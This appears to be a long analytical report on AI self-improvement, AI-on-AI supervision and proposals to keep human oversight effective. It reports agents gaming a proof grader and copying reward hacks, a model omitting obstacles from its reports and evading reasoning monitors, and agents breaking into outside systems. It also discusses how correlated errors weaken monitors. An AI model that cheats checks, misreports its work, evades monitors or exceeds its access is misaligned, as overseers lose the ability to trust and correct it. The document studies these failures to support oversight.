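The companies can also measure AI's use in their daily work, beyond the few chosen problems used in experiments. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reported that the company's research staff used 3.1 working days of agents' time for every day of their own. Only a tiny part of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

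EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the newer figures, which OpenAI published in November.

| Tasks that researchers gave to agents | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of a person's work, March | 23% |
| Two to four hours, October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours, March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours, October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems, August to October | 79% |
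| Writing code for running and serving models, August to October | 25% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the increases do not measure ability alone. Such a change could raise the success rate, if researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more of it, or lower it, if they come to trust agents and give them harder work.

An agent that can complete many tasks unaided may still be unable to complete most projects unaided. If a project consists of ten tasks and an agent has a 46 percent chance of succeeding at each, it will finish about one project in 2,400 with a single attempt at each task. If it can tell when it has failed and make up to four attempts at each task, it will finish about 41 percent of projects. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent may fail four times for the same reason, but the calculation shows why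 recognising failure matters so much. The agents in the shadow evaluations easily recognised when a machine had crashed but were poor at recognising when an idea was not working.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff. The staff figure is well short of what Cotra calls parity, the stage at which losing the agents would hurt more than losing all the people. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

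People at OpenAI have also shown that they can stop part of the work. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August, managers imposed further restrictions on the company's Astra model because of signs that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but about 85 percent of what was freed went to experiments with other models, so the total amount of work hardly changed.

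Google DeepMind reported much less change. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that people remained involved although AI had automated some parts. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google's own measure of its models' abilities had been rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

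A few weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview, describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) adds that he did not claim the process runs by itself, and that he expects people to keep overseeing it.

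The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kavukcuoglu was using "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps researchers design and debug its successors, which falls between a tool and a closed loop. His evidence included a faster release schedule, with four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November. These were versions of one generation that balanced speed and depth differently, so a company could release them quickly without making discoveries any faster. Some real change since October is also possible. The two accounts also had different audiences. Reporting more acceleration in a safety document invites demands for more precautions, while reporting it in a newspaper interview makes the company look successful.

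### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers behind the shadow evaluations, had set out the sceptical position a year earlier. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and will remain a tool that people can control. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and expect each stage to have its own limit on how fast it can move. A model that does very well in a test may still be of little use to a hospital that has to reorganise its work, satisfy regulators and answer for mistakes.

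They doubt that more research output automatically means more progress, even within AI. The number of AI papers has grown exponentially for years, but researchers have tended to crowd around popular ideas, and for decades most neglected the neural networks that all of today's leading models use. Agents that produced thousands of papers could make this crowding worse.

Kapoor's doubts also come from experience with faulty evaluations. *Research Statement* describes a study of papers in leading political science journals that used complex machine-learning models to predict civil wars. Every paper that claimed such models did better than a decades-old statistical method had evaluated them incorrectly, and the advantage vanished once the errors were corrected. Kapoor also mentions that AI systems fail at tasks as simple as finding the right reference for a paper. That example is now dated, given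 the literature reviews that impressed his own graders in 2026, but the warning about evaluations still applies.

Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about supervision. They expect a growing share of human work to be controlling AI, and think companies will want this control because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. This is plausible where mistakes are visible and the company pays for them. The Polish labour ministry, by contrast, faced few consequences for a wrong score and gave its clerks five minutes to check each one.

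Anthropic has two replies to people who stress the importance of research judgement. The first is that progress in AI rarely depends on brilliant ideas. Inventions such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, and fix it, which agents are already good at. By Amdahl's law, if choosing directions is 5 percent of the work, automating the rest could make research up to twenty times as fast without any improvement in AI's judgement, given enough computing power.

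This is the stronger part of the reply, because it relies on abilities agents have already shown. But a researcher who directed twenty times as many projects would no longer do the work that taught her which directions were promising.

The second part is that "research taste" may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as it learned to explain jokes and solve riddles. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in Anthropic's test of next steps is consistent with this, but METR's verdict on the tests that models designed shows that some kinds of judgement still had far to go. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told reporters that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that much more work was needed to understand why.

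Training may decide the matter. As Salvaggio pointed out, recent gains have come largely from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer. If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, a company could train agents on its verdicts in the same way, and their judgement might improve quickly. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations rejected two papers that deserved it, which is encouraging, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well, because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, the test included no good papers.

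### Results that would count against each side

The sceptics' case would be much weaker if newer models passed the test that Opus 4.8 failed. To pass, agents would have to do about as well as good researchers on perhaps ten or twenty unpublished papers, with graders who did not know whether a person or an agent had written each answer. A rise in Anthropic's 20 percent figure to around 50 would weaken the sceptics' case just as much, because it would mean that a model could match researchers at moments when they had chosen well. A further rise in the 64 percent figure would be much weaker evidence.

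The claim that judgement will improve like other skills would look doubtful if several more generations of models kept breaking records on fixed scores while their open-ended papers failed for the reasons Africa and Nguyen gave. Anthropic could still fall back on its first argument, that progress does not need much judgement. Evidence against that argument would have to come from a laboratory where agents did nearly all the engineering but models improved no faster than before, even with plenty of chips. Google's October report describes something like this, though people were still involved in most of its code changes.

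Agents' papers could also keep failing while AI progress speeds up. The sceptics would then have been right about what agents can do but wrong about how much it matters. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before suggests this may be happening, and Kirgis and colleagues concede that faster progress may not depend on the skills they tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as showing no clear bottleneck ahead. A shortage of judgement could be a bottleneck that has not yet slowed progress, because agents can still find so many improvements without it.

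*AI as Normal Technology* claims that society will adopt AI slowly. Refuting this claim would take evidence from hospitals, courts and factories, which none of these results would provide.

These tests also need people who can grade the research. Kirgis and colleagues covered only two papers, partly because each review took days of work by people who had already spent months on the question. If agents start to answer questions that no person has worked on, graders will lack that background.

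## AI agents that supervise other AI agents

Companies already use AI agents to check other AI agents, mainly because there are too many for people to watch. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026). Agents also act faster than people can read, and a supervising agent may eventually have more knowledge of their work than any human grader.

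People then keep the less frequent jobs of writing the rules, reading summaries and hearing appeals. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reviews coding agents' actions and reasoning after each session and sends suspicious cases to people (IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026)). *A Society of Researchers* (2026) mentions a more extreme design, in which agents also make the operating rules and people only settle disputes. In 2026, an experiment at Google DeepMind showed how all of the human jobs can fail within half an hour.

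### A mathematics conference with 100 agents

*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describe a Google DeepMind experiment on how a large group of agents would work together. The company had not planned to test for cheating. One hundred agents, all running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Some statements were easy, and others were unproven conjectures.

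The agents could post on a public board, send one another private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof that the automatic grader accepted. The first accepted proof of a statement closed that statement to all other agents. The instructions forbade cheating, with a penalty of zero credit. Agents could also complain to the organisers.

The contest began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that gave it credit for proofs that didn't prove anything. Other agents learned the trick from the library, and 27 minutes later the group had received credit for the remaining 34 problems without solving them.

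| Agents | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the trick |
| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Worked on real proofs until no problems were left |

More agents reported cheating than cheated. The whistleblowers posted warnings, stopped work in protest and sent the organisers bug reports with suggested fixes. But they could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise anyone. Nobody monitored the complaints during the contest, and the researchers read them afterwards.

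The rule against cheating failed because nobody enforced it. One agent, having seen false proofs earn credit, wrote that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". A summary would not have helped the organisers much, since it would have reported that all 71 problems were solved. The group averaged one problem every 92 seconds before the trick and one every 48 seconds afterwards, so the pace would have looked only mildly surprising. To suspect cheating, a reader would have had to know that some of the problems had defeated every mathematician who tried them. The appeals were accurate and detailed enough to give the organisers the information they needed, but nobody was reading the inbox.

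### How an accepted cheat spreads

One contest cannot show why the agents copied one another, though The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on the causes, with about 20,000 agents and with the design and predictions fixed before each experiment. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules prohibited getting around the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

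Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and all the figures below are from that model. The figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
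| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Among agents that had seen no cheating, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this. The statement accurately described the grading, and someone writing such rules could easily include it without expecting harm.

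Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, this time without a label, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The share of all agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds, but reached only 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings.

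Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when the record marked it as accepted. The library was already full of accepted false proofs when the whistleblowers at the conference spoke up, which may explain why they achieved so little.

The 94 percent is probably near the upper end of what to expect, because honest code could never pass the faulty test and every agent had to either fail or cheat. At the conference, 14 of the 38 agents that noticed the trick (37 percent) used it. Models also differ. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, but another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

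The habit of cheating does not always last. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. The rate fell to 39 percent when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore be an easy precaution.

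### Errors that both sides share

A supervisor that makes the same mistakes as the system it supervises will approve those mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more mistakes in common. When one model graded a weaker one, it marked their shared mistakes as correct, which inflated the weaker model's score. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adds that as errors become harder to spot, people will probably defer more to AI supervisors, even as the supervisors' errors become more alike.

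Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1−p₁) · p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 10 percent. If their errors were independent, 1 percent of false claims would get past both. In one of the paper's tests, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family, which would let 4.2 percent past both, and 0.26 for models from different families, which would let 3.3 percent past both. Halving each model's error rate would help more than using different families, bringing the same-family figure down to 2 percent.

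Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts of 15 models from the models' internal activity. Pairs of models from different families accepted 8.9 percent of false claims, and pairs from the same family accepted 9.8 percent. With a second method of reading the verdicts, the different-family pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

Adding more supervisors has a similar limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about n / (1 + (n−1)r) independent votes. With r at 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and adding more judges would never raise the total above 2.6. At that correlation, approval of a model by nine monitors amounts to roughly two independent opinions. When all nine judges agreed,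 they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. Panels can still be useful, since the 21 AI judges in *SynthAVE* (2026) were worth only about 2.6 votes but together beat every one of their members.

A model can also be too lenient towards its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate an action as safer when it appears earlier in the conversation as their own. In one test, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, so tests that use stored examples can make a monitor look better than it is. Asking for the verdict in a new conversation avoids much of the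 problem, but it would not remove blind spots that come from training. The copy of Claude that reviews Anthropic's code would share those blind spots with the copies that wrote it.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recommends that monitors always be different models from the ones they watch, ideally from a different family. The small benefit that Gorbett and colleagues measured does not settle this, because they tested factual claims and Anderson is concerned with conduct. If something in a shared environment leads one copy of a model to misbehave, other copies are likely to follow. Copies do behave alike. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. Vaid's results also support Anderson, since the OpenAI model nearly always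 copied an accepted cheat and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

### Alerts that reach people too late

Even a monitor that detects every problem is of little use if the damage is done before anyone responds. An organiser who checked the conference's inbox once an hour could easily have missed the whole episode.

A prompt alert may not be enough either. On 27 June 2026, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in a test, and the staff on call decided to let the test continue (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI apparently learned of this only when Hugging Face disclosed it, as Fortune (2026) reported. The people who received the June alert had weeks to act and the power to stop the test, but they misjudged the activity.

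According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since reversed the order of events in its own tests. When an automatic monitor detects an agent trying to escape from a test, it now blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person. If the person responds slowly, the company loses time, but the agent does no further harm.

Halting a task until a person reviews the blocked action would take less staff time than one might expect. Anthropic's general monitor blocked about 21,000 actions in August. If every block had halted a task until somebody had spent five minutes reviewing it, the reviews would have occupied about 11 full-time people. The idle agents would be a larger loss, and a company racing its competitors would be tempted to let them restart by themselves.

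### The case for AI supervisors

AI supervisors can read every decision, which matters most when faults are rare and serious. Suppose again that 100 of a month's billion decisions are dangerous, too few for a person to find by reading random samples. A monitor that reads them all and recognises 90 percent of the dangerous ones will find 90. If it also flags one harmless decision in 10,000, it will raise about 100,000 false alarms that month. Anthropic's monitors already flag that many transcripts in a week, so a large company could afford to have people check every alarm.

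There is also good evidence that a model can recognise misconduct it would commit itself. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment was the same model as the agents that cheated, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. However, the cheats were fairly obvious to anyone who read the code. A third of the agents that then saw the rejected cheats cheated anyway, and Vaid suggests testing whether removing those cheats from the shared record would stop this.

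At the conference, nearly two thirds of the agents that noticed the trick refused to use it and objected, although nobody had asked them to police the others. They learned of the trick through the same library that spread it. According to The Next Web, cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. The researchers proposed keeping the channels open and adding penalties and a way to settle disputes.

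AI criticism can also help people judge work that is too hard for them. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which people answered questions from an advanced English examination. Working alone, they got 34 percent right. They got 59 percent right when they could see a small AI model's answers, and 67 percent when they could also see its critiques of those answers. When the model's critiques of its own critiques were added, they got 64 percent right. The models were small and there were few questions, but the result suggests that adding more layers of AI criticism does not always help.

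### What the person at the top needs

A person at the top of such a chain needs some evidence that the agents below did not select, such as random samples or the results of tests with planted violations. If a supervising agent catches all of 59 planted violations, the person can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 5 percent of similar violations. Gorbett and colleagues offer a check that works even when the person doesn't know the right answer. The person asks the supervising agents separately about a claim and its opposite, for instance that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If the agents accept both, they are wrong about at least one. This check cannot catch agents that are consistently wrong, so it works best alongside planted violations.

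The person should also see the verdict each supervisor reached before conferring with the others, because a summary of their discussion could easily leave out the one objection that mattered. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the shared facts favoured the wrong option and the decisive facts were spread among individual members. Groups of its best model chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

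Finally, complaints have to reach somebody who can stop the work and reverse what the system has accepted. Vaid's results suggest intervening early, and accepting work only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see. The person hearing the complaint may not need to be as expert as the agents. Few people could have judged all 34 false proofs in an afternoon, but one whistleblower had built a small file showing that the trick worked. An organiser who paused the contest could have run that file and seen the grader accept a proof that proved nothing.

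## Proposals to keep human supervision effective

An AI company would lose far more by pausing its research than the afternoon that organisers of the agents' mathematics contest would have lost by pausing the contest. The managers who could order a pause also have to consider competitors. Companies, researchers and policy groups have therefore proposed rules for when people must decide whether to continue, and ways to give them the time and knowledge to decide well.

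### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that commit them to precautions once their models reach certain levels of ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two such levels for self-improvement.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Carry out AI research with no human help |
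| How OpenAI would know | Its own tests and judgement | A superhuman research agent, or new generations in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months |
| What OpenAI must do | Meet a set standard of security | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI gives a model generation that takes only four weeks as an example of the Critical level. It explains that progress this fast could create risks that its current oversight would miss. The company has promised in advance to use its power to halt at that level, which would give people time to work out how to supervise such a model.

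In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first model rated High in self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, stayed below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Security is the only safeguard the framework lists for a High rating in self-improvement, so the rating did not by itself require OpenAI to slow its research or invite outside reviewers, though OpenAI did increase its monitoring. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the company credit for admitting the rating but doubts that its precautions would be enough when they matter most.

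He also quotes findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that affect supervision more directly than the rating does. Astra is more capable than its predecessor, but it more often left known obstacles out of its reports on its own work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the Critical threshold would take effect too late. Seven months at five times the old speed would bring almost three years' worth of progress before OpenAI had to stop. Three months would bring only fifteen months' worth, but the framework doesn't define "several months" or a generation. A superhuman research agent could trigger the halt earlier, though somebody would have to decide that the agent was superhuman. At OpenAI, an advisory group of company leaders makes a recommendation,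 top management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The post adds that self-improvement was the only tracked risk that no outside evaluator had examined when OpenAI documented an earlier model, GPT-5.5.

The post recommends a halt once AI can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. This would make the decision more independent and harder to reinterpret. But METR, which developed the measure the post proposes, finds these abilities increasingly hard to measure.

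It can be hard to tell whether a company has crossed an earlier threshold. Anthropic set its early warning at a doubling of research speed, and METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it. But METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, so a company could argue either way. A fivefold speed-up would be much harder to dispute, but by then the research would be moving too fast for most reviews.

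OpenAI has also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, avoid adding meaningfully to the overall risk, and remain more careful than the competitor. Even with these limits, if every leading company had such a clause, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them.

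Events in the summer of 2026 showed what a halt might look like. The framework prescribes the same response to a Critical rating in cybersecurity, and on 7 August OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), besides the two-week pause in one kind of training, the company kept its largest planned training run on hold and let many experiments with Astra resume only once they met stricter security rules. Smaller training runs continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. In November, OpenAI released both GPT-6.2 models with a Critical rating for cybersecurity.

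The threshold therefore had an effect, and OpenAI says that the new security rules cost it a great deal and delayed its research. But OpenAI also decided for itself what would count as stopping and when it could start again. Rules written in 2023 may well need revision, but if a company revises them each time a model comes close to a threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold still prevents anything the company wants to do.

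The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is working with developers and researchers to prepare guidance on risk. Its staff see broad agreement that self-improving systems need new oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like". Jackson, who directs the institute's research on AI security, asks which arrangements of people and models call for stronger safeguards and how to distinguish routine development from recursive self-improvement.

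A rule about arrangements could cover, for instance, whether a model may start a training run without a person or change the tests its successor has to pass. An inspector could check this from a company's access permissions, without estimating whether research had become two or five times faster. But a laboratory could get around such a rule by putting one employee between two automated stages, having her approve everything, and classifying the whole process as routine. The same problem makes the top two steps of Epoch AI's scale hard to tell apart.

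### A human decision before each successor

Thresholds apply only once a model is dangerous enough. Another proposal is to require a human decision before both the training and the release of every model generation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced training runs that use reinforcement learning.

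OpenAI's eventual aim is a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Airlines and nuclear power stations already rely on such reports. OpenAI calls the idea aspirational for AI because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

Deciding before training is better than deciding at release, which would miss models that a company uses only for its own research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. OpenAI has closed part of this gap for Astra, which had to pass an evaluation of its behaviour before the company used it more widely inside, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). A decision before training also lets people stop a model before it exists, when they lose least by refusing.

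How well supervisors can use that power depends on how much time they have. Suppose a company reserves a quarter of the time in each generation for reviewing the latest model, and nobody may start training the next one until the review is over. Suppose also that the evidence always fills 1,300 pages.

| Time between generations | Working days for the review | Pages a day | Which of METR's 2026 reviews would fit |
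|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 65 | 20 | The eleven-week study and the ten-day evaluation |
| 6 months | about 32 | 40 | Only the ten-day evaluation |
| 3 months | about 16 | 80 | Only the ten-day evaluation |
| 1 month | about 5 | 240 | Neither |

The company could hire twelve times as many readers, or let them begin while the model was still training. Neither would help with faults that take time to appear. If a fault shows up only after three months of use, a company that builds a new model every year learns of it nine months before the next one is due. A company that builds one every month would already have three successors, each built with the help of the faulty model or its descendants. It would then have to investigate four models, and perhaps withdraw them all.

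The company could instead keep the original 65-day review. If building a model took three weeks, each generation would last almost four months, and a competitor that spent only a quarter of its time on review would complete nearly four generations for each of the company's. The company would face intense pressure to shorten the review. To accommodate more frequent releases, OpenAI's framework already uses automated tests for every model, with deeper investigations when the advisory group asks for them. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but the group has to judge from the automated results whether to look further.

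One way to protect the decision to approve a successor is to make refusal the default. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for urgent alerts during training, and expects staff to pause the activity when a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the same rule applied to successors, a review that ran out of time would delay the next model instead of allowing it to proceed. Managers could still undermine the rule by treating doubts as resolved whenever the deadline arrived.

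A required signature shows little about the evidence behind it. Similarly, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives supervisors a stop button but doesn't guarantee them time to decide whether to press it. If the previous model writes the safety case, the reviewers are in the same position as the manager with her four-page summary. Two California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September 2026 address independence. One would create a process for designating qualified outside organisations to assess AI risks, and the other would set rules on the independence of AI auditors. An outside assessor could repeat the tests from the original records if the company had to wait for the result.

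### A slowdown that competitors can verify

Some leaders of AI companies want to slow down together, because a company that slows down alone will fall behind. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects laboratories to slow their work voluntarily. He promises in an essay that OpenAI will hold back on its own when necessary, but adds that "broader interventions are required" (quoted in *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, a thread on the company's forum). Within days, OpenAI also published an account of its progress towards self-improvement, which Kahn (2026) discusses alongside Pachocki's warning in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*.

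The chief executives of the AI companies Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence have backed a joint statement that Clark reproduces. It says that an "option to buy time" may be needed, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Anthropic supports a conditional pause. It expects that it would slow down or temporarily stop if the other leading developers did the same and there were reliable ways to verify this. It could pause alone immediately, but thinks this would mostly change which company was in the lead. If the least careful developers caught up in the meantime, everyone might be less safe.

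A pause would give supervisors more time, which is what they lose most when new models follow each other quickly. It would also make it easier for them to stop development, because a manager who refused to train a new model would not be letting a competitor take the lead. Anthropic accepts that an agreement to pause would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

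The hardest part of enforcing a pause is detecting secret training. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The chips and electricity it needs have many other uses, and whoever continues in secret could take the lead. If models improve at twice their old pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic's, a laboratory that kept training throughout a six-month pause would make as much progress as once took a year.

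Detection could also become harder during a long pause. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. If research continued at that rate, a training run that needs 90,000 chips today would need about 10,000 in two years, and inspectors would have to watch many more buildings. A pause on large training runs alone would therefore become easier to evade. But restricting research on algorithms would mean supervising what people and agents do on ordinary computers, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

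Countries have solved similar problems before. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, but notes that such arrangements took decades to build. That long lead time is a good reason to start work on verification before anyone has agreed to a pause.

Antitrust law is also an obstacle for companies in the United States. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI developers to coordinate the pace of their work and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that they could discuss safety. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had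 said that work on safety need not wait for a waiver.

The subscribers' complaint has some basis in principle. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to offer customers less, and a joint slowdown would do that, whatever its purpose. The law fails to restrain the automated firms in Critch's production web, yet it could discourage companies from slowing down together. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

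A slowdown required by law would avoid most of this difficulty, since companies would not need to agree among themselves. Lehane, who heads global affairs at OpenAI, wants Congress to make safety requirements mandatory and governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *public policy agenda* asks for CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, to give priority to tracking progress towards self-improvement. The centre would then have its own evidence of an acceleration instead of relying on what companies chose to publish.

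Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have also proposed that laboratories prove their safeguards at each of a series of shared limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. This serves supervision more directly than a limit based on ability alone, because a company would have to stop once it could no longer see what its model was doing. The proposal does not specify where the limit lies or how a company would pass the check.

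A slowdown could become symbolic if it stopped the wrong work. When OpenAI cut the computing power for Astra experiments in August, most of the freed computing power went to other models. An industry-wide pause could have a similar result if companies stopped training their largest models but let agents keep improving the software. Even a pause that stopped the right work could achieve little if nobody were assigned to study the existing models during the extra months.

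### Research that needs a human partner

People who no longer take part in research will gradually lose the ability to judge it, however much time they have. To prevent this, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) proposes that developers build AI that is good at working with human researchers, rather than AI that can replace them. Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, call this "co-improvement".

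Developers would treat collaboration as a skill, as they did coding. They would design tests of how well a model works with people at each stage of research, from choosing a problem and planning experiments to analysing errors. They would then train models to do better on those tests. Weston and Foerster expect people to learn from the process too, so that people and models improve each other. They would judge success by the quality of the research, not the number of papers.

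They argue that this is faster than trying to remove people, because people and AI are currently good at different things and major advances have taken much human effort and many dead ends. They also argue that it is safer, because people could steer the work at every step, whereas a system told only to "solve AI" might ignore human needs. The shadow evaluations support the argument about speed for the models of mid-2026, since an experienced partner could have stopped the agents from giving up good ideas too early.

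Co-improvement would mainly restore human supervisors' competence and access to information. A researcher who helped to plan an experiment knows what it was meant to show without having to work this out from a report. Co-improvement would do less for independence, since people find it hard to judge work they helped to produce, and it would give nobody new power to stop the work. It would also slow the work down, and Weston and Foerster might count this as a benefit only where the human contribution improved the result.

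Competition is the main difficulty. In the earlier example of Amdahl's law, AI did nine weeks' work in 0.9 weeks, and a person's part took another week. A laboratory that dropped the person's part would finish in less than half the time. Keeping the person would produce more successful projects per month only if it more than doubled the success rate. At present, a person might well make that much difference in open-ended research. But if AI worked a hundred times faster than people, the person would have to make success about twelve times as likely, which is impossible once AI alone succeeds more than 8 percent of the time.

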